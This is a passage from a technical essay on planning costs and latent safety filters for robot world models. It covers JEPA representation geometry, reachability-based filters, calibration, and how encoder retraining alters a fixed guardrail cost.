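Sakib and colleagues moved the hand and the object independently in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and compared the effects on the cost. Shifting only the hand by 5 cm produced a cost 2.6 to 14 times higher than leaving only the object off target. A planner using this cost solved none of the 72 episodes that required moving the object, even with exact simulator dynamics, although a linear read-out could locate the object from the same features.

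*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the latent distance between two images tracks the true difference in task state, such as the position and angle of a block. For LeWM, the rank correlation was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on Cube, in which a gripper moves a cube. For DINO-WM, it was 0.70 and 0.46. Read-outs recovered most of the task state from both models, so LeWM's latents contained this information even though the distances between them barely reflected it.

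The explanation is that a read-out can multiply a faint signal until it is as large as needed, whereas a fixed distance takes it at the size it has. If a direction in latent space has variance λ, it contributes 2λ on average to the squared distance between two unrelated states. Hu, Zheng and colleagues call this contribution metric leverage. In their proof they construct a latent state in which some coordinates hold the task variables multiplied by a small factor α and the others hold unrelated Gaussian noise. Dividing by α recovers the task variables exactly. With a single task variable among n coordinates, the correlation between squared latent distance and squared task difference is

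ρ = 1 / √(1 + (n − 1)/α⁴)

With n = 192 and α = 0.5, ρ is about 0.02. At α = 1, where the task variable is as prominent as every other coordinate, ρ is still only 0.07. In the warehouse example, if distance to the nearest person occupied one direction of a perfectly Gaussian latent space, it would account for 1/192, or about half a per cent, of the average squared distance between latent states. LeWM's penalty pushes all directions towards equal variance, so it gives distance to the person no more weight than the pattern on the floor.

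Sometimes the latent state is also too coarse. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, read the position of a robot's hand from LeWM's latent states in a cube-stacking task. The median error was 3.2 cm, but the task's success test allowed only 2 cm. Three large pretrained encoders also exceeded this tolerance, the best of them with an error of 2.1 cm.

Planning also fails more often when the training images vary in irrelevant ways. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, redrew the same Push-T recordings in 24 visual styles without changing the physical motion. A plain LeWM-type planner succeeded in 72% of trials with one style and in 9% with 24, even though the current image and the goal image always shared a style.

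### Reshaping the representation

One remedy is to keep distance as the cost but train the encoder so that it better reflects differences in the task state. Hu, Zheng and colleagues do this with a method called SCALE. During training, SCALE samples pairs of images and computes the squared distance between each pair's latent states and between the true task states recorded by the simulator. It adds a third term to LeWM's loss, equal to one minus the correlation between these two sets of distances. The planner is unchanged and needs no simulator data.

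The distance gets its meaning from labels and from the designer's choice of which variables count as the task state. To test whether any use of the same labels would work as well, the researchers trained a second model to report the task state through a read-out, without constraining the distances between latent states. Its read-outs were very accurate, and more accurate than SCALE's on Push-T and Cube, but it planned less well than SCALE on four of the five tasks.

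Hara and Suzuki use read-outs with labels chosen from the task's own success test. If success depends on the hand and the cube, they train the model so that a linear read-out can recover both positions from encoded and predicted states, then discard the read-out. Supervising both positions raised success on the stacking task by 5 points. Training on the hand position reduced the read-out error to 0.14 cm, far inside the tolerance, but supervising the hand alone did not raise the success rate. In a related system with a frozen encoder, supervising only the object lowered success by 7.7 points, so supervising only some of the relevant variables can evidently be worse than supervising none.

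Shi and colleagues use the robot's own actions, which every robot log already contains, as labels. They train the encoder so that a small network can predict from two successive latent states which action came between them. This discourages the encoder from merging the outcomes of different actions, and with 24 visual styles it raised success on Push-T from 9% to 77%. It would be of limited help for a guardrail, because the training rewards the encoder for keeping what the robot's actions change, but not the movements of a person who walks about independently of the robot.

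### Changing only the cost

If the latent states already contain the needed information, it may be enough to measure distance differently. You, Tao and colleagues leave the encoder and predictor alone and build a graph from the training images:

1. They encode a random sample of training images and link two latent states if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of a link is the ordinary distance between its ends.
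2. They compute the shortest path through the graph between every pair of states.
3. During planning, they attach the predicted final state and the goal state to their four nearest graph states each. The cost is the length of the shortest route between them, including the attachments. If the two states are already close neighbours, the ordinary distance serves as the cost.

Each link covers a short stretch where ordinary distance is reliable, and the chain follows the curve of the surface. At the farthest offsets, this raised the success rate from 27% to 95% on TwoRoom and from 81% to 100% on Reacher.

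Replacing the shortest paths between graph states with straight lines, while keeping the attachments, cut TwoRoom success to 41%, so the graph does more than keep the planner close to familiar states. The method helps less on tasks with contact. An image of a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks like an image of one that has closed on it, and the two may well be neighbours in the graph, even though only the closed gripper can lift the cube.

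Sakib and colleagues also build a graph from the training recordings, but they use it to choose a nearer target. The planner aims at a recorded state a few links ahead on the route to the goal, and then at the next one. On Push-T, this worked well only after they added a large penalty for jumping from one recording to another. In a typical jump, the block's position changed by 22 pixels with no recorded push that could have moved it.

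Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, use only the most predictable latent directions in the cost, instead of following the surface. They model the step from one latent state to the next as s' = As + noise. Since the Gaussian penalty keeps the variance of every direction at 1, the noise has to restore any variance that A removes. In the simplest case, a direction that keeps a fraction λ of its value at each step receives noise of variance 1 − λ². With λ = 0.99 the noise variance is about 0.02 and the direction is highly predictable, while with λ = 0.1 it is 0.99 and the direction is almost pure noise.

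The method does well in mazes but adds little on manipulation tasks. It also depends on the training penalty. When Jang and Ryoo retrained the model without it, the gain on TwoRoom disappeared.

None of these three methods needs labels of the task state. The distance gets its meaning from the recordings and reflects reachability, which covers what is near what, what follows what, and what persists. That suits navigation, but persistence is a poor guide for a guardrail because people are less predictable than fixed objects such as shelves.

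### Learning the cost from recorded routes

Yu and Ye train a small network, f, on top of LeWM's frozen latent states and define the cost through the distance between its outputs. Each training example consists of three states from one recording: a starting state, a nearer one k steps later, and a farther one some steps after that. With d for the learned distance, the loss is

max(0, m + d(start, near) − d(start, far))

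so training stops adjusting an example once the far state is farther away than the near one by the margin m. The only supervision is the order in which things happened.

They also tried summing this cost over every predicted state, as LeCun's scheme does, instead of scoring only the end of the plan. On Cube, success fell from 63% to 4%. A gripper has to approach and grasp a cube before carrying it, and the sum penalizes these necessary states because they are still far from the goal. An agent with both a guardrail and a goal distance would need to apply the guardrail to every state of a plan, but apparently not the goal distance.

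In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) train a small adapter on recordings the planner gathers itself. The planner starts close to the goal, where plain distance works, and the adapter learns to give later states of successful runs a lower cost than earlier ones. They then move the starting points farther away. In DotWall, another two-room task, the adapter learned from about 6,100 runs with the wall in one place. When the researchers moved the wall and doorway, it still ordered 86% of pairs of positions correctly, compared with 72% for the unadapted distance.

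This procedure needs someone or something to report whether a run reached its goal. It also treats later images in a successful run as better than earlier ones. If the robot brushed past a packer on its way to the bay, the adapter would learn that being past the packer is progress, and the order of the images would not penalize passing so close.

### Using the training objective as the cost

In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) do not add a cost after training. The predictor in their system, S-JEPA, receives the current state, a sequence of actions and a noisy version of the future latent state, and learns to restore the clean version. Its training loss is the squared error of the restoration.

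During planning, the goal takes the place of the future state. The system adds noise to s_goal, and the network restores it given the candidate actions. The cost is the restoration error, which is low if those actions could well lead to the goal. Summed over all noise levels with suitable weights, this error gives an upper bound on −log p(goal | actions), up to a constant, so a low cost indicates that the actions make the goal likely.

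The ordinary distance is the special case at the highest noise level. Nothing of the goal remains visible there, so the network can only return the average of the futures that the actions allow, and the error is the squared distance from that average to the goal. But when an action can have different outcomes, the average may be a state that never occurs. Hu, He and colleagues tested this with a wall that has two door slots, only one of them open, and no visible sign of which. The distance favoured plans that stopped against the wall opposite the goal, because that state was nearer to the goal than the average of getting through and being blocked. S-JEPA succeeded in 86% of trials, while the same predictor with the distance as its cost succeeded in 42%.

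Averaging is also dangerous for a guardrail. Suppose a packer behind a shelf is equally likely to step out, which would put her 0.4 metres from the robot, or to stay where she is, 2 metres away. A linear read-out of the average latent state would give the average distance, 1.2 metres, and g would be zero. But g would be 0.6 if she stepped out and zero if she stayed, so its expected value is 0.3.

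S-JEPA also accepts typed instructions. The network learns from annotated recordings which latent states fit which sentences, then generates a goal state from the instruction at planning time. In CALVIN, a simulated environment with a robot arm at a table, it completed more tasks from an instruction than from a goal picture. On a real arm, it completed 94 of 100 trials from an instruction and 85 from a picture, while the plain-distance baseline completed 60. Here people supply the meaning in words, but someone first had to annotate recordings (1% of the CALVIN data).

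The table lists one result per method. The tests differ in their tasks, starting distances and planners, so the gains can't be compared across rows.

| Method | What it changes | Where the meaning comes from | Success with plain distance → with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE (Hu, Zheng and colleagues) | Encoder | Task states from the simulator | TwoRoom: 83% → 93% |
| Success-test labels (Hara and Suzuki) | Encoder and predictor | Quantities in the success test | Cube: 69% → 72% |
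| Shortest paths (You, Tao and colleagues) | Cost | Neighbouring training images | Push-T, 100 steps: 13% → 28% |
| Nearby targets (Sakib and colleagues) | Target and scoring rule | Recorded routes | Push-T, 150 steps: 5% → 71% |
| Projection (Jang and Ryoo) | Cost | Predictability in recordings | PointMaze-UMaze: 42% → 97% |
| Learned time order (Yu and Ye) | Cost | Order of states in recordings | Average of four tasks: 33% → 63% |
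| Adapter (Mylonas and Spyropoulos) | Cost | Order of states and a success signal | DotWall: 54% → 98% |
| S-JEPA (Hu, He and colleagues) | Predictor and cost | Goal picture or instruction | CALVIN: 31% → 57% (picture), 63% (instruction) |

### Why a good average is not enough

Developers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error on recorded data. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove that a planner's performance depends on something else. Let D(p) be the true cost of a plan p and D̂(p) the cost that the planner predicts. The planner chooses the plan p̂ with the lowest predicted cost, while p* is the plan with the lowest true cost. Let ε be the largest difference between D̂ and D over all the plans the planner considers. Then

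D(p̂) − D(p*) ≤ 2ε

The proof takes three steps. The true cost of the chosen plan is at most its predicted cost plus ε. Its predicted cost is at most that of p*, since otherwise the planner would have chosen p*. And the predicted cost of p* is at most its true cost plus ε.

ε can be large even when the average error is small. In the earlier warehouse example, the person detector was right 99.9 per cent of the time, yet the planner chose one of the few routes on which the detector missed the packer. An error that makes a bad plan look even worse does no harm. You, Zhang and colleagues use the term "holes" for bad plans whose cost is underestimated. Holes tend to lie away from the training data, so the average error, which is computed on recordings, doesn't reflect them.

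In experiments on TwoRoom and Push-T, the rank correlation between a model's validation loss and its planning success was close to zero (0.024). Three Push-T models with nearly equal losses succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of trials. Prediction accuracy on the states the planner reaches had a correlation of 0.62 with success. These figures are rough because each condition had only three training runs. The researchers also report that the accuracy measure was not useful for choosing between models.

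In this theorem, D is the latent distance between the true final state and the goal, so ε covers only prediction errors. The TwoRoom test with the simulator as predictor had no prediction errors, and the planner still failed four times out of five. But the three steps of the proof hold for any pair of costs, so D can also stand for what the operator really wants. Then ε also includes every case where the latent distance misrepresents the world, and the planner's loss depends on the worst of them.

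Hu, Zheng and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two sources of error. Even if all predictions are exact, the chosen plan can be worse than the best candidate by up to 2√(M(1 − ρ)) standard deviations of the candidates' true squared distances to the goal, where M is the number of candidates and ρ is the correlation between latent and true squared distances. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, this is about 3.5 standard deviations. This is a worst case, and planners usually do better, but even a correlation this high guarantees very little about the single plan that the robot carries out.

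### What an example can specify for a guardrail

One example is often enough to specify a goal, because the robot has to reach only one of the many states that would satisfy the operator. If it could park anywhere in a bay, aiming for the photographed spot only gives up some freedom. One example is usually not enough for a prohibition such as staying a metre away from people, because the robot has to avoid every state in which somebody is closer than that, and a photograph shows only one of them.

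Suppose an engineer photographs a packer half a metre in front of the robot, encodes the picture as s_bad, and penalizes any state whose distance from s_bad is less than some radius r. The picture also shows the aisle, the lighting, the packer's clothes and the position of the robot's arm, and all of these affect the distance. A state with a different packer equally close in another aisle may therefore fall outside the radius, while a state with the first packer at a safe 1.2 metres may fall inside it. Making r large enough to cover the second packer would probably also penalize many safe states in the first aisle.

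According to Hu, He and colleagues, instructions have an advantage over goal pictures because a picture "fixes details the planner cannot act on" in the time available. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) describes the same difficulty in agents that encode the whole camera image. If a repainted wall fills much of the view, the encoded state includes the wall as well as the goal. Changes to surfaces hurt almost every type of agent in the comparison more than any other single change.

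The flattening of the distance is a bigger problem for a guardrail than for a goal. Beyond a small neighbourhood of s_bad, all states look about equally far away, so a large distance is no evidence that a state is safe. The failure is also harder to notice, because a guardrail that misses a dangerous state returns zero, exactly as it does for a safe one. With a goal, the operator will see the robot stop in the wrong place.

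The engineer can add more pictures and penalize closeness to any of them. But ten positions of the person, twenty aisles, five kinds of lighting and fifty workers already make 50,000 combinations to cover. An encoder that ignored clothes and lighting would reduce the number considerably, though the engineer would have to check that it does ignore them.

The remedies for goal distances only partly apply to danger. Shortest paths through training states would need recordings of people in danger, and they would still not show where danger begins, since a state with a packer at 0.95 metres is very close to one with her at 1.05. The order of events in a recording contains no information about danger. An instruction such as "someone is within a metre" works better because it describes the whole region. However, S-JEPA turns a sentence into sample goal states. Each sample is still a single point,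 while the risk of a plan is the total probability of all the states in the region.

Labels like those used in SCALE could give the distance to a person more weight in the latent space, but the guardrail would still need a boundary. To place it, the engineer needs examples from both sides, each labeled safe or unsafe. Even a recent method for specifying safety constraints by image needs such labeled examples.

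## Guardrail costs learned from labelled failures

Roboticists already use labelled examples to train latent safety filters, which separate safe latent states from dangerous ones. These filters are the most developed working counterpart of a guardrail cost. They check each action the robot is about to take and substitute a safer one if the predicted result is too dangerous.

The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. Engineers had mostly used it to prevent collisions, with hand-designed states and known equations of motion. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applied it to the latent states of a world model. The resulting filter could therefore cover failures that are easy to see in an image but very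 hard to define by a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

### From labels to an override

People label each recorded image as safe or failed. The encoder turns the images into latent states, and training fits a small network, l, to output positive values for safe states and negative values for failed ones. The loss is max(0, δ − l(z)) for a safe state z and max(0, δ + l(z)) for a failed one. It reaches zero when every safe state scores at least δ and every failed state scores at most −δ.

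This classifier recognizes only failures that have already happened. A robot that has jerked the bag upwards may be certain to spill the sweets before any of them has fallen out. The filter therefore also needs a value V for each state:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state. V(z) is the lowest score the robot will meet from z onwards if it acts as safely as it can. If V(z) is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable.

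Before each action, the world model predicts the next state z′. If V(z′) is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the robot takes the action that leads to the highest V.

Suppose a heavy warehouse robot can be in four states, with these classifier scores:

| State | Situation | l | Possible next states | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rolling slowly, packer 4 m ahead | 0.9 | B (speed up) or D (turn off) | 0.7 |
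| B | Rolling fast, packer 2 m ahead | 0.6 | C (too fast to stop) | −0.8 |
| C | Packer 0.5 m away | −0.8 | D (back away) | −0.8 |
| D | Parked in a side aisle | 0.7 | D (stay) | 0.7 |

The parked robot in D stays parked, so V(D) = 0.7. Backing away from C does not undo the failure, so V(C) = min(−0.8, 0.7) = −0.8. B leads only to C, so V(B) = min(0.6, −0.8) = −0.8. In A the better action is to turn into the side aisle, which gives V(A) = min(0.9, 0.7) = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter stops the robot from speeding up in A and makes it turn instead. The classifier alone would let it speed up, because nobody is within a metre in B and l(B) is 0.6.

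Strictly speaking, the equation for D says only that V(D) is at most 0.7, because V(D) appears on both sides. Working systems use a version with a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

This has exactly one solution, which is 0.7 for D. Nobody can fill in such a table for latent states with hundreds of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues train a network to approximate V by reinforcement learning (trial and error), running every trial inside the world model.

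In LeCun's terms, l is a guardrail cost with its sign reversed. V is similar to the critic, but it keeps the worst value of l over time instead of estimating a later cost. The filter also forbids actions that a weighted cost would only penalize, so a configurator has no weight to turn down.

Another advantage is that the filter can stay outside the planner's search. If the planner chooses its top-ranked action without consulting the filter and submits only that action, the filter's errors cannot influence the choice. This protection is incomplete because training picks the fallback actions by maximizing V, so it can exploit V's errors. A planner that submits a new action after every rejection is also searching against the filter again, and may find an action that the filter wrongly accepts.

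### Results on a robot arm

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. They trained their world model, a version of DINO-WM, on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the arm lifting the bag without a spill, and 150 of it spilling sweets. They then deliberately trained a poor control policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the open bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 runs with it, and in 3 of those 4 only a single sweet fell out. Without retraining, the same filter also restrained a human operator who pulled the bag up sharply, and it did not interfere with a well-trained policy.

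These are good results for a hazard that nobody knows how to write as a formula, and the labels take little effort because each is a yes or a no. In a simpler test with a simulated car, where the exact answer can be computed, the filter worked from camera images and kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states. A version that received the car's true position kept it safe for 246.

The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder gave the new bags suitable latent states but the predictor had not learned how a stiffer bag moves. They say their implementation lacks formal assurances, and that even a perfectly solved V would guarantee only that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

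The filter also needs recordings of failures, since it cannot protect against outcomes the world model has never learned to predict. The warehouse guardrail counts any distance under a metre as a failure, so an engineer can record plenty of harmless examples with a slow robot and a volunteer standing 80 centimetres away.

A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels also tends to jump from a high score to a low one at the boundary, and V jumps there too. The filter then can't detect that an action is bringing the robot closer to failure, so it intervenes at the last moment with a drastic correction. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that a filter of this kind prevented spills but often kept the arm from lifting the bag at all. Without collecting more labels, they added a penalty on steep slopes in l and trained V on the task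 policy's actions as well as the safety policy's. The arm then completed the task safely in 80% of trials, up from 38%.

### Choosing the constraint with a picture

All these filters use a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify the constraint at run time by showing the robot an image of what to avoid. In the hardware test, a robot arm sweeps small objects across a table, and the image shows the objects lying where they should not go.

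AnySafe trains a small network, the projector, on top of the latent state to keep irrelevant details of the picture from affecting the comparison. The training labels give how far apart the objects are in two images, so similarity after projection depends mostly on the objects' positions. The system measures this similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two projected vectors.

The projector was essential. In a simulated driving task with 50 different constraint images, AnySafe wrongly rated about 8% of the unsafe states as safe. When the researchers removed the projector and compared the original latent states, it wrongly rated 48% as safe. The constraint image specifies which positions to avoid, but training the projector on labels is what made the system compare states by position. On the arm, this training required 300 labelled recordings.

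The researchers also tried computing V from the projected states alone. The fallback policy then kept the car safe for only 50% of the starting states, compared with 92% for the full system, because the projector had discarded the car's heading. A representation can evidently be good enough for recognizing a failure but lack information needed to avoid it.

AnySafe sets its similarity threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method for meeting an error rate chosen in advance. Suppose a user has marked 99 pairs of images as showing the same failure, and wants the filter to recognize 90% of such pairs. The engineer ranks the pairs from most to least similar and sets the threshold at the similarity of the 90th pair. A new pair is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling inside the threshold. The engineer can change the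 target without retraining anything, and a higher target makes the robot keep a wider distance from the failure.

Calibration is one of the best arguments for learned guardrails because it works even with a mediocre detector, by setting a more cautious threshold. But its guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, and a planner that searches for low costs does not produce typical cases. In AnySafe, the guarantee also covers only the similarity measure, not the value V computed from it. The method has been tested only with constraint images that the world model saw in training.

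### When the world model predicts wrongly

V can be no better than the predictions it comes from. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model of a simulated car, trained on data that never showed the car entering one forbidden zone. When the model was given actions that would drive the car into that zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside it. V was therefore high for the actions the filter should have blocked.

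To fix this, they train several predictors and treat disagreement above a calibrated threshold as a failure in its own right. The filter then avoids unfamiliar situations, much like the penalty on unfamiliar states that Byrnes considered. It worked on a real robot arm pulling blocks from a Jenga tower, where the training data lacks most of the ways the tower can fall.

However, the predictors can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this with a simulated car that drove at 1.5 times its usual speed in a slippery zone. The predictors had not been trained on the zone, yet their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed.

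Cao and Bansal instead use the errors the robot can observe. After each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state ẑ with the state z that the encoder computes from the new image, and records the distance ‖z − ẑ‖. From the recent distances it sets a radius q, which grows when the predictions have been bad. It then evaluates the next action by the lowest value near the predicted state:

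V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

When the predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter interferes little. In the slippery zone, q grew immediately and the filter steered the car away in time.

The researchers tested the filters in 480 runs on a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded attempts, including misses, to see how many each filter could rescue. When the world model was given outdated images, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter. It takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but still fast enough for the arm. It has no formal safety guarantee, and it can respond only after the world model's predictions have started to go wrong.

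### Hazards the camera does not show

Some dangers are invisible in the image from the start. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied two such dangers on a robot arm.

In one task the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter whose world model used an ordinary camera and an infrared one lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, the filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials. A linear read-out of the ordinary-camera model's latent states still classified 87% of images correctly as safe or overheated, but most of the images were safe. When the researchers weighted both classes equally, accuracy was only 63%.

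The remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The encoder still receives ordinary images, but the model must also predict the infrared images. With this change, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The latent states contained no more information about overheating than before, so the robot had apparently learned what lifting does without learning to detect the temperature. It compensated by lifting the pan earlier than necessary, and the temperature at which it did so varied widely.

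In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens but does not show beforehand whether the bottle contains rice. Here the filter closely resembled LeCun's scheme. It simulated 16 planned actions, computed a failure probability for every predicted state, and used the highest. With the camera alone, it put the probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake once in 50 trials.

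The researchers then calibrated the thresholds so that each version should let through about 12% of spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, both let through 14%. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the version with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the camera-only version in 18%. Calibration thus made the camera-only filter about as safe as the other, but only by making it refuse most of the harmless actions.

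Similarly, if the warehouse robot cannot tell whether a packer is behind a shelf, a calibrated guardrail will make it slow down at every shelf, as a careful human driver would.

### Why a guarantee about latent states is not one about the world

The latent state can also leave out a hazard that is visible in the image. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that standard JEPA training can leave out even information essential for control. They consider unstable modes, directions in which a small disturbance keeps growing unless the controller corrects it, like the lean of a balanced pole.

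Suppose a system has an unstable part and a stable part, and the stable part evolves independently of the unstable one. If an encoder keeps only the stable part and rescales it to a standard Gaussian, the predictor can reach zero prediction loss while the Gaussian penalty is also at its minimum. These are the two terms of LeWM's loss, so the loss can be minimal even when the encoder has discarded the unstable part. The proof shows that this can happen, and in two small simulated systems the trained encoders distorted the unstable direction so badly that the controller failed.

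In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) analyse how such a loss affects a safety guarantee. One of their examples is a cart that balances a pole while staying on a four-metre track. If the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed, the latent model can still be perfectly accurate, because the pole's motion does not depend on where the cart is. Two simulated runs had the same pole motion but started the cart at different positions and speeds. Their latent states were identical throughout, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

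At the two-second mark, only one of the two runs had failed, but no function of the latent states and actions could distinguish them. This includes V, every classifier trained on the latent state, and the observed prediction error that Cao and Bansal rely on. A proof that the latent state stays in a safe region would be correct for both runs but would not establish that the cart was safe.

The guarantee does carry over, with a margin, if what the encoder discards can only do limited harm. Let h be the true safety of a state, here 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end. Suppose a controller keeps a latent safety score φ from becoming negative according to the latent model, and φ does not exceed the true safety of a chosen reference state for each latent state. Mootz and colleagues prove that

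h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

The first margin, Lγ/α, covers prediction error. Here γ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, L is the steepest slope of φ, and α sets how quickly the controller lets φ fall. The second margin, D, is the largest amount by which true safety can fall below the reference among states that share a latent state. To guarantee that h stays above zero, the controller has to keep φ higher by both margins, and the engineer has to check that it can. If the encoder discards the cart's position, D is infinite and no choice of φ can provide this guarantee.

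The researchers also trained 60 small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra loss that trained them to output its position. Prediction error did not distinguish the two groups, and was slightly larger on average with the extra loss. The median estimated D was 0.80 without the extra loss and 0.03 with it. By these estimates, the bound left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss, and for none of the others. Nearly all the encoders kept the cart on the track in practice, so the extra loss mainly improved an engineer's chances of proving that the cart would stay there.

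### Three places for the safety labels

If the latent state lacks the information, the engineer has to decide where in the system to use the labels. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares three options in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a block that the camera can see is placed at random in the maze. An action counts as hazardous if the ball hits a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

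To compare the latent states themselves, the researchers group similar latent states and actions into cells and imagine a filter that accepts or refuses each cell as a whole. If a cell contains both safe and hazardous actions, the filter can't refuse the hazardous ones without refusing the safe ones too. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in these mixed cells, which is also the smallest share of safe actions the filter can refuse while refusing every recorded hazard.

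The filters the researchers ran used trained classifiers, which can also make distinctions within a cell. They calibrated the thresholds of all three to accept about 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other.

| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
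|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a frozen world model | 96–97% | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model's training loss | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate encoder cut these figures to 6% and 1%.

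In the first row, the filter on the frozen world model met its target of accepting about 2% of hazards, but it accepted 15% of those caused by the block, which it could not detect. This is a weakness of calibration, because the target is an average over all hazards, and most of them involved walls. A warehouse filter calibrated mostly on shelves could likewise meet its target and still miss many hazards involving people.

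The frozen world model had been trained with the remedy that Toso and colleagues propose for lost unstable modes. Like the method of Shi and colleagues, this remedy trains the encoder to keep information about whatever the robot's actions can change. The ball's pushes don't move the block, so the remedy didn't train the encoder to keep information about the block.

"Hard-wired" means something different in each design. A classifier on a frozen world model is closest to LeCun's description, since it reads the agent's own latent state and doesn't need to change after training. But keeping the classifier fixed helps little if the encoder has discarded information about the hazard, and the cost function as a whole is fixed only while the encoder is also frozen.

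When the world model's training loss includes the labels, the guardrail helps shape the state it later takes as input. The guardrail is then part of the learning process, and is hard-wired only if all training stops. In the maze, this design kept little more of the block than the first design did. The cart experiment was more encouraging, but its encoder received the true physical state instead of images, and its labels gave the cart's exact position. The maze study tried only one weight for the label loss, so a higher weight or more detailed labels might have worked better.

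A guardrail cost comes closest to being hard-wired when it uses a separate encoder, trained only on the labels and then frozen, because changes to the planner's world model then don't affect how it scores an image. It is still a trained detector, though, and the evidence for its advantage comes from a single maze, without hardware tests.

The maze filter also cannot simply replace the guardrail in LeCun's scheme. Its inputs were the current images and one proposed action, whereas LeCun's guardrail has to score every predicted state of a plan. Those states exist only in the planner's latent space, and the filter's separate encoder cannot take them as input. The filter would need its own predictor to check twenty steps ahead.

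## What retraining the encoder does to a fixed cost

Most of the safety filters above used an encoder that had finished training. LeCun's agent would keep learning from its observations, so the meaning of the numbers in its latent state could change after an engineer has hard-wired the guardrail. Byrnes raised this puzzle in 2023 about an immutable cost that takes changing latent states as input.

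A commenter replied that immutability is a matter of degree, and that an immutable module is one that engineers revise very slowly, from one version of the system to the next. He suggested that they could also slow the world model's learning so that the cost and the people overseeing the agent keep up with it. This would make the problem rarer, but each new version of the encoder would still change the input to the old cost.

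### Four changes to a two-number state

Suppose the warehouse robot's latent state is two numbers, z = (z₁, z₂), where z₁ is the distance to the nearest person in metres and z₂ is the robot's speed in metres per second. The guardrail is then max(0, 1 − z₁). No trained encoder is this tidy, but the example shows what retraining can do to a cost whose formula stays the same. Assume the predictor also learns the new encoding, so the planner predicts as well as before.

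**Rotation.** A robot passes 20 centimetres from a packer at 2 metres per second. Its state is (0.2, 2) and its guardrail cost is 0.8. Retraining then rotates the latent space by a quarter-turn, so that (z₁, z₂) becomes (z₂, −z₁). The same situation now has the state (2, −0.2), and its cost is max(0, 1 − 2) = 0. The formula's input is now speed instead of distance, so it penalizes driving slower than one metre per second. A robot parked four metres from the nearest person has the new state (0, −4) and gets a cost of 1.

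A half-turn would be worse because it reverses the sign of both numbers. The cost becomes 1 + d, where d is the distance to the person, so a planner would lower it by driving towards the person.

A rotation leaves the distances between states unchanged, so a cost based on distance to an example can still work after one. Suppose the engineer penalizes all states within 0.5 of a recorded near miss at (0.5, 2). The state (0.2, 2) is 0.3 away, so it is penalized. After the quarter-turn, the new encoder maps the picture of the near miss to (2, −0.5) and the other state to (2, −0.2), which are still 0.3 apart. But if the engineer kept only the old vector (0.5, 2) and not the picture, the distance is about 2.7 and the guardrail no longer penalizes the state.

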